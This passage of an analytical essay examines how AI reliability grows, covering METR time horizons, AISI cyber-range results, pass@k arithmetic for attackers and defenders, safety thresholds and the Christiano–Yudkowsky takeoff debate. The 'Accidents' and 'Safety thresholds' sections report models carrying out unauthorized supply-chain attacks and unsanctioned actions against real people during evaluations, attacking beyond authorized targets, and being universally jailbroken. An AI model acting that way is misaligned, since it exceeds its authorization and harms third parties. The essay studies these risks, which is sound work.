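Across many models, though, METR describes the two trends as "very similar" and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

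*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides some support for parallel trends. It reanalyses METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks, and compares METR's usual curves, in which each model has its own $\beta$, with a version in which all models share one. A shared $\beta$ makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model. The shared-$\beta$ version predicted results on held-out tasks better by 11 of 12 measures, so the ratio is probably fairly stable, or at least the data are too noisy to show how it changes.

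If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon stays constant, the task length at which a model becomes unreliable grows in proportion to its ability. With a ratio of five, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes falls below 80% reliability on tasks longer than 2 minutes, and a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours does so on tasks longer than 2 hours. Users who give each new model the same one-hour tasks will see it become reliable at them, while users who always give the newest model the hardest tasks it can handle will see the same failure rate every year.

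### From half reliable to mostly reliable

How long does that take? Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every $D$ months and is always $r$ times as long as the 80% horizon. When models first reach 50% on tasks of length $L$, their 80% horizon is only $L/r$. It has to grow by a factor of $r$ to reach $L$, which takes $\log_2 r$ doublings:

$$\text{delay} = D\,\log_2 r.$$

With a ratio of 5 and a doubling time of 4 months, the delay is $4 \times 2.32 \approx 9$ months.

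The ratio was 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5. The fitted curves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) imply a ratio of 4 or more for nine of ten recent models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. Estimates of the horizons' doubling time have fallen. METR's horizons doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The most recent estimate is about 3.6 months, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes from a report in The Information.

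| Doubling time | Delay if the ratio is 4 | If it is 5 | If it is 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 16 months | 17 months |

At the current pace, models go from completing half the tasks of a given length to completing 80% of them in about seven to nine months. Higher success rates take much longer to reach. If the curve with a ratio of 5 also held at the extremes, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Closing that gap would take 7.7 doublings, or well over two years even if each took only 3.6 months. Nobody has measured whether the curve holds at such high success rates.

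The delay is shorter when the test is repeated success on the same task, although this is stricter than a single success. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, used METR's runs to calculate the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding on all four attempts (pass^4). This horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, a delay of only four to five months. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, the four-attempt horizon would be more than five times shorter, at least for curves with a ratio of 4 or more. The measured gap is smaller because a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again.

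### Very long tasks

These figures are least certain for the newest models. METR's January 2026 task suite had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or longer, twice as many as before (METR, 2026), but still too few to measure those models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with this suite are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study that extends separate trend lines for the 50% and 80% horizons, leaves models with such measurements out of its fit.

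On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer ones and open-ended ones that require judgment. The exponential trend continued, and Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week. If the usual ratio of about five still holds, their 80% horizon would be around one working day.

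Models did worse on the tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two of them. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The delay formula can't be applied to work like designing tests, because it measures delay from the point when models succeed half the time.

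### Is an hour always an hour?

Nguyen and Fithian question what the exponential growth means, though they do not challenge the growth itself. They used which models solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

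This also affects the delay, because the 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5, at 20 and 25 minutes, lie in this flat stretch. Where success barely depends on task length, a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way, so the ratios of 4.6 and 5.5 are less exact than they look. Human times are also uncertain, because METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

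Longer tasks may also not follow the same line. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten out or rise steeply beyond the current range, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either change.

Zhao cites a stronger criticism by Jonas Moss, who allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The 80% horizon for a typical task of a given length then differs by about a factor of ten from the 80% horizon for a task picked at random. This is 3.3 doublings, or around a year at the current pace, which is longer than the delay of eight or nine months. That delay is therefore a weak guide to when AI will be dependable at one particular job.

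*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of tasks and human testers, not as measurements of a mechanism.

### Tasks a model always solves and tasks it never does

GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks close to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of them, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six attempts would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of them ($2 \times 0.5^6$).

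The pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same outcome. A curve that predicts success from task length alone, and treats attempts as independent, gives about 60%. Many of the matching pairs involve tasks far above or below the model's ability, where agreement is expected, but the excess over 60% shows that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty for a given model.

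This narrows the disagreement with the Princeton study, because a model can succeed only half the time and still be fairly consistent. By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, GPT-5's consistency on tasks near its horizon would be at least 0.67, since two thirds of them score 1. If its success rates on the remaining third were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its overall consistency would be about 0.78. METR would still count it as only 50% successful on these tasks. The benchmarks also differ, and customer service or web research may produce more variation than METR's self-contained software tasks.

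It also changes what "brittle" means here, because GPT-5 gave consistent results across attempts on two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. It could do some two-hour tasks and not others, and a user who didn't know which were which would experience that as unreliability. As horizons grow, many individual tasks might go from never solved to always solved within a generation or two. Following the same tasks through successive models would test this, but the average curve for each task length can't.

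METR doesn't reword its instructions or make tools fail at random, so its runs don't test those kinds of brittleness. A model could have a long 80% horizon and still fail when the instructions are paraphrased.

### The same steps inside a longer task

The shape of the success curve has tempted people to read it as a history of a single task. In 2025, Ord (cited by Zhao) observed that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for every minute of human working time. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

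$$p(t) = 2^{-t/H_{50}}.$$

This predicts a 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The ratio is higher for most recent models, and Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this. If each task has a constant risk of failure but some tasks are riskier than others, the risky ones account for most of the early failures, and the tasks that remain are mostly easy. The average risk then falls with length even though the risk within each task never changes. Even a risk that rises during each task could produce the same curve. Repeated runs on the same task narrow the possibilities, and Zhao finds no evidence in them that the risk declines. For several leading models it appears to rise. But that conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

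Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple steps, each using an entry from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B carried out the same 100 chains at two lengths, eight times each. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when asked for 24, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when asked for 48. With gpt-oss-20b, increasing the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

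Longer lists contributed most to the problem. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt but lowered success on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points. Asking for more steps without changing the lists made little difference to Qwen3-8B's performance but hurt gpt-oss-20b's.

This is brittleness in the strict sense, because a longer list shouldn't affect steps that use only its beginning. It differs from the errors that Sinha and colleagues found in long running totals, which were worse when the transcript contained earlier mistakes, because here the model becomes less accurate on the early steps as well. Zhao's task is artificial and both models are small, so we can't assume the effect is the same size in METR's agents. But a model that is reliable on short tasks may be less reliable when the same work is part of a longer task.

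### Real work inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. OpenAI has begun to publish how well agents do the work its researchers give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published a second report with the same title, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on November 18.

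According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take humans two to four hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, so an average is a poor guide to how agents do on any one kind. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

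In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to argue against the popular reading of METR's chart. METR had not measured all the newest models, so Naam used horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

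An intern can do some tasks lasting days and still have a horizon of 12 minutes, because it may not do the longer tasks reliably. But the two OpenAI figures also suggest an unusually wide gap between the length of tasks completed half the time and the length of those completed most of the time. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% horizon at around two hours, ten times the 12-minute horizon. The ratio on METR's tasks is about five. The comparison is rough because the figures may come from different months.

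Naam lists three objections from critics: that the index might not be the best measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some of the tasks are impossible. The first objection has some force against the larger numbers. METR's November result of about a working week at 50% implies roughly 8 hours at 80%, not 26.7. But 8 hours is 40 times as long as 12 minutes, so the gap doesn't depend on the index. If Anthropic is far ahead, that would affect the comparison with September's best models, but not the comparison that matches models.

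Impossible tasks could partly explain why the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is so high. Suppose 10% of delegated tasks can't be done, whatever their length, because a file is missing or the request rests on a mistake. An agent must then complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the ratio would otherwise be the usual five, this shortens the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter, which raises the ratio to nearly nine. That would account for only a small part of a fortyfold gap.

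Other differences probably matter more. METR's human testers don't know the project, so a task may take them much longer than it takes the researcher who delegates it. For this reason, METR says its times likely overestimate how long an expert needs. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The research group Epoch AI saw a similar shortfall when it gave six leading models real tasks from its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

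Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the delay of seven to nine months won't apply to this kind of work, because that estimate depends on rapid doubling. But four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat even though the agents would do much better on the tasks they were given a few months earlier.

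## Computer hacking: when occasional success is enough

An unreliable model can already be dangerous in the hands of someone trying to break into a computer network, who can often try again and may need only one success, whereas a researcher who delegates work to an agent wants it done properly the first time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of successive model generations since 2023. Its results support the claim that performance is unreliable at first and becomes reliable later, though like other behavioural tests, they reveal little about mechanisms.

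### From single exercises to whole networks

In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades these exercises by the experience a human would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks, which require under a year of experience, less than 9% of the time in late 2023. The best models reached just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires ten years of experience. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

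Averages like these don't show how consistent a model is on any one exercise. Cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, are more informative because the model repeats the same task. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is a newer and much better protected company network.

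| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
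| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 could use only 10 million tokens per attempt, a tenth of what the later models got on The Last Ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 and later published its weights. TechInformed reports the model's result, which comes from a joint British and American assessment.

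Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones clearly show brittleness across attempts, since the same model sometimes got through the same network and sometimes didn't. It often got far even when it failed, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. If every step were equally hard and the model never recovered from a mistake, a 96.3% success rate per step would give a 30% chance of completing all 32, and 98.4% would give 60%. A small gain in reliability per step could therefore explain the later checkpoint's improvement from 3 to 6 completions, without any new method. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the improvement could also be due to chance.

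The pattern looks different on the Zero Energy network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and an OpenAI model released a few months later succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (a technical fault cut short a twelfth run). None of the three OpenAI models that AISI tested there showed occasional success, though OpenAI's models may have gone through such a stage. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or tokens, so its true success rate may not have been zero.

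AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, contains no planted route for the attacker to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is the best hint in the hacking results that the models became reliable because they worked in a new way, but it only describes what the models did, and earlier models may have had weaker versions of the same skills.

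The perfect scores show robustness only to repeated attempts on the same network, which AISI did not vary. No security team was watching it, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Twelve successes also don't rule out some unreliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

### Reliable on the parts before the whole

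AISI also uses isolated exercises to estimate time horizons. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's internal estimate from February 2026 that the 80% horizon for hacking had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

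Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study involving ten security professionals found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the horizon became hard to measure. AISI had only six exercises that take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

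Yet GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones only three times in ten. These models had become dependable at long, separate exercises but were still unreliable at combining many steps into one attack. Whether hacking counted as brittle or robust in spring 2026 therefore depended on which of the two tests one used.

### Fifty attempts

Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty (pass@50) is

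$$1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

A company that needs fifty correct results in a row faces the opposite problem. To have a 90% chance of getting them, it needs a success rate per attempt of

$$0.9^{1/50} \approx 99.8\%.$$

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 50 | 50 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 92% | practically 0% |
| 95% | practically 100% | 8% |
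| 99% | practically 100% | 61% |
| 99.8% | practically 100% | 90% |

An improvement from 5% to 95% would be a large gain on most benchmarks, but it makes little difference to this attacker, who would probably have got in anyway. The company still can't rely on the model at 95%, because the model would get fifty correct results in a row only about 8% of the time.

It also takes only one genuine success to show that an attack is possible. Showing that a product is dependable takes much more evidence. A company that wants to be 95% confident that its product succeeds at least 99.8% of the time would have to see about 1,500 successes in a row.

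The attacker's calculation is wrong if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over many networks, and the model can always break into one in twenty of them but never into the others. Fifty attempts on the same network then have the same 5% chance of success as one attempt. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they hit can try fifty different networks, and the chance that at least one is vulnerable is again about 92%. So if a model fails consistently, that gives a particular company some reassurance, but it gives companies in general much less.

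Failures can also alert the defender. If each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of getting the attacker shut out for good, the chance of ever getting in, even with unlimited attempts, is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

With a success rate $p$ of 5%, this gives 34% if one in ten failures leads to a lockout and about 10% if half do. We can't estimate $d$ from AISI's ranges, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The security company Irregular tests the ability to avoid detection separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on isolated exercises rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. Average success in evasion, the skill that matters most for repeated attempts, hardly changed, going from 51% to 52%.

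Finally, each attempt costs money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Fifty attempts at $168 each would cost $8,400, and an attacker could run many of them at once. That cost might deter someone who hopes to steal a few hundred dollars, but probably not a serious criminal group.

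An attacker can also spend more on each attempt instead of making more attempts. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A 5% success rate therefore applies to a particular budget and set-up, and an attacker who spends more may get a higher rate.

### When unreliability limits harm

In hacking and elsewhere, how much an unreliable capability matters depends largely on what the user loses when an attempt fails and how easily they can recognize a success. An attacker either gains access or doesn't, so they need no expertise to pick out the one attempt in fifty that worked. The AI's unreliability therefore offers little protection when attempts take little effort or money and failures go unpunished.

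Instructions for laboratory work are harder to check. AISI scored model-written protocols on a ten-point scale, but had to have selected ones tested in a real laboratory to confirm that they were feasible. If only one protocol in twenty works and each test takes materials and skilled labour, a user with little of either may give up before finding it. Unreliability limits harm here as long as protocols remain hard to test, though it would limit harm less if a model could also identify which protocol to trust.

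Defenders can also benefit from a model that succeeds only occasionally. A company can run it many times to search its own software for flaws, discard the false alarms and fix the real flaws. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, so the defender has to find them all.

### Accidents

Criminal hacking is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, whereas nobody intends the harm in an accident. Unreliability can limit accidents, because people rarely give important work to a system that fails most of the time, but they come to trust one that nearly always succeeds, which gives it many chances to fail.

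Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's data on its coding agents. In a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious kinds of misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks. If the flags fall on separate tasks at random, a fifty-task demonstration has a 97% chance of producing none, but a company that then gives the model 10,000 tasks should expect about six.

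A good result on one test may also not carry over to another. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack anything beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In September 2026, however, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks on software or services that others depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right because the tests measure different situations, but they suggest that a model's restraint can be brittle when conditions change, even as its hacking becomes more dependable.

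AISI disclosed a real accident of this kind, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine evaluation of their abilities in 2026. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack. The agents didn't fail for lack of skill, and a higher success rate at hacking would have made such an incident more dangerous.

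### Safety thresholds

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and take extra precautions when a model reaches them. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the threshold above "High" is "Critical". OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". According to Thesis9, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

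These criteria cover what a model can do but do not specify a success rate, so an ability that works only sometimes can count. This makes sense when the concern is misuse. The first criterion also requires breadth, so one lucky break-in would not meet it.

Outside testers also often count occasional successes. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges from one suite, 7 of 11 long scenarios and all 22 medium and hard isolated exercises "at least once". The last figure doesn't mean Sol was fully reliable, since its average success rate on the evasion exercises was only about half. Despite these results and working attacks on several real systems, OpenAI placed Sol at High rather than Critical.

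OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra after the model reached Critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AISI thinks the model's results on Zero Energy support that rating. But Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, though it still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as hardened, since Zero Energy follows many standard security practices but had nobody defending it.

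A Critical rating doesn't mean that ordinary users can get the same results, because AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals, according to Thesis9. But occasional success is enough for an attacker here too, because the safeguards have to stop every attempt to get around them. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing safeguards that works for many different harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Finding one can become much harder, however. For two models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second.

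If a threshold doesn't specify a success rate, it is also hard to decide when a model is safely below it. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 25%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, evaluators would need 59 independent failures in a row. Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker with fifty attempts has a good chance of getting in.

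## Do weak early versions give warning of strong ones?

A hacking ability that works one time in twenty is already useful to an attacker, so defenders want to know about it before it gets that reliable. If abilities start out brittle, testing for weak versions should give defenders this warning, as long as those versions appear early enough for people to react and the tests detect them.

### Christiano's argument

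The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a well-known case for early warning in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The essay is about AI powerful enough to transform the world, but the same reasoning applies to any ability that people want to build. It has three steps:

1. A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself.
2. Somebody therefore builds the worse version first, and does so months or years earlier, not hours.
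3. The worse version is almost as useful, so people put it to work and its effects are hard to miss.

The step about timing rests largely on an economic argument. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could only transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits during those six months.

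Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or roughly 3% growth a year. If Christiano is right, the world will go through several years of abnormally fast growth before output doubles in a single year.

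### Reactors, aircraft and chimpanzees

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about the essay in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, accepts that a worse version always comes first in some sense. He thinks people can find precursors for any invention in hindsight, but that this doesn't help them much at the time.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to argue against the step about timing. Only an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, the reactor was almost able to do so. A small change in how fast neutrons multiply determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows about 22,000-fold if each is 1.001 times as large. Yudkowsky expects something similar from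 AI that improves itself, since each improvement may or may not be enough to produce a bigger one.

The aircraft example is an argument against assuming that a slightly worse version is almost as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but the prototypes weren't planes that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. There was an earlier version, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

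Yudkowsky also doubts that useful AI must have visible effects. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time. And people may see the effects without reacting as Christiano hopes, which Yudkowsky thinks happened with Covid.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Chimpanzee brains are fairly similar to ours, yet chimpanzee technology is nowhere near ours. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve their abilities in both. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while the systems are still weak. Yudkowsky replies that the example still proves that a small change to a brain can produce many new abilities at once, and that nothing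 guarantees AI developers will find a more gradual path.

Christiano has a similar answer to examples such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly outclassed earlier Go programs. He thinks such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that only small teams had worked on, and become unlikely once companies invest heavily. He still gives a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even his gradual takeoff is fast. Once AI doubles the speed of AI research, he thinks the next doubling may take six months and the one after that three.

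AI programming tools provide a partial test of the two views. In 2021, Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and progress from Codex to today's agents has roughly matched that. This supports Christiano's view but isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky said he would not have been greatly surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. His firmer predictions are about systems much more capable than today's.

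The two could agree about the underlying progress and still disagree about whether it gives warning. The summary's example is an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but it gives warning only to people who are measuring the right thing.

### Smooth progress and sudden scores

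*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks on which models score close to random guessing until they reach a certain size, and well above it after that. It calls these abilities emergent because extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted them. If such abilities are common, weak early versions often give no warning of strong ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. The expected score is $p^{20}$, while the average number of mistakes is $20(1-p)$. For six imaginary models, each better than the last, this gives:

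| Success rate per step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first three models would most likely all score zero, even though the third makes far fewer mistakes than the first. Someone who looked only at the scores would see no progress for several generations and then a sudden jump.

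Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only completely correct answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then made the test larger, and even the smallest model got more answers completely right than chance would explain. So it already had a weak version of the ability, which the original tests were too small to detect.

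The same paper also examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores: whether the model's output exactly matched the target text, or whether its top choice in a multiple-choice question was correct.

#### What survives the objection

Some jumps remain even when performance is scored on a gradual scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures the probability that a model gives to the correct answer in two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. This probability can rise by tiny amounts, but it began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues' small networks succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, and the same split appeared when each network was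 scored by its worst error on any single token.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Their measure divides the total improvement by the median step between models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

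A score that improves gradually may also not be the one that matters. Someone who needs a program to run doesn't care that it has two mistakes instead of ten if it still won't run. For that user, the jump from 12% to 82% in the table is real, even though the improvement behind it is gradual.

For early warning, though, it's enough if any score starts to rise in time. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average, a few months before Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in some of its attempts. Counting steps gave a warning that counting completed attacks did not. But a finer measure doesn't always give early warning. For the elementary skills that Baherwani and colleagues studied, even the probability of the correct token stayed very low until shortly before the model acquired the skill.

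### Detecting an ability while it is rare

The simplest way to look for a rare ability is to let the model try many times. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. That takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to extrapolate from fewer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict success over up to 1,000 attempts, and checks the predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem.

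*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that $n$ attempts per task can't determine how a model would do with more than $n$. With one attempt per task, the imaginary Models A and B look the same, however many tasks the test contains, although Model A, which solves every task half the time, would solve far more of them with four attempts. A second attempt would distinguish these two models, but other pairs would still look identical. Any forecast beyond $n$ attempts has to assume something about how difficulty varies between tasks, and the data can't confirm that assumption.

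#### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this kind of assumption explicit in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether a model that behaves well in a small test will produce something dangerous once it has many users. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. This probability gives information even about queries that have not yet produced the behaviour.

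They then looked at how this probability grows for the most dangerous queries as the number of queries increases. Based on the statistics of extreme values, they assumed that

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-b},$$

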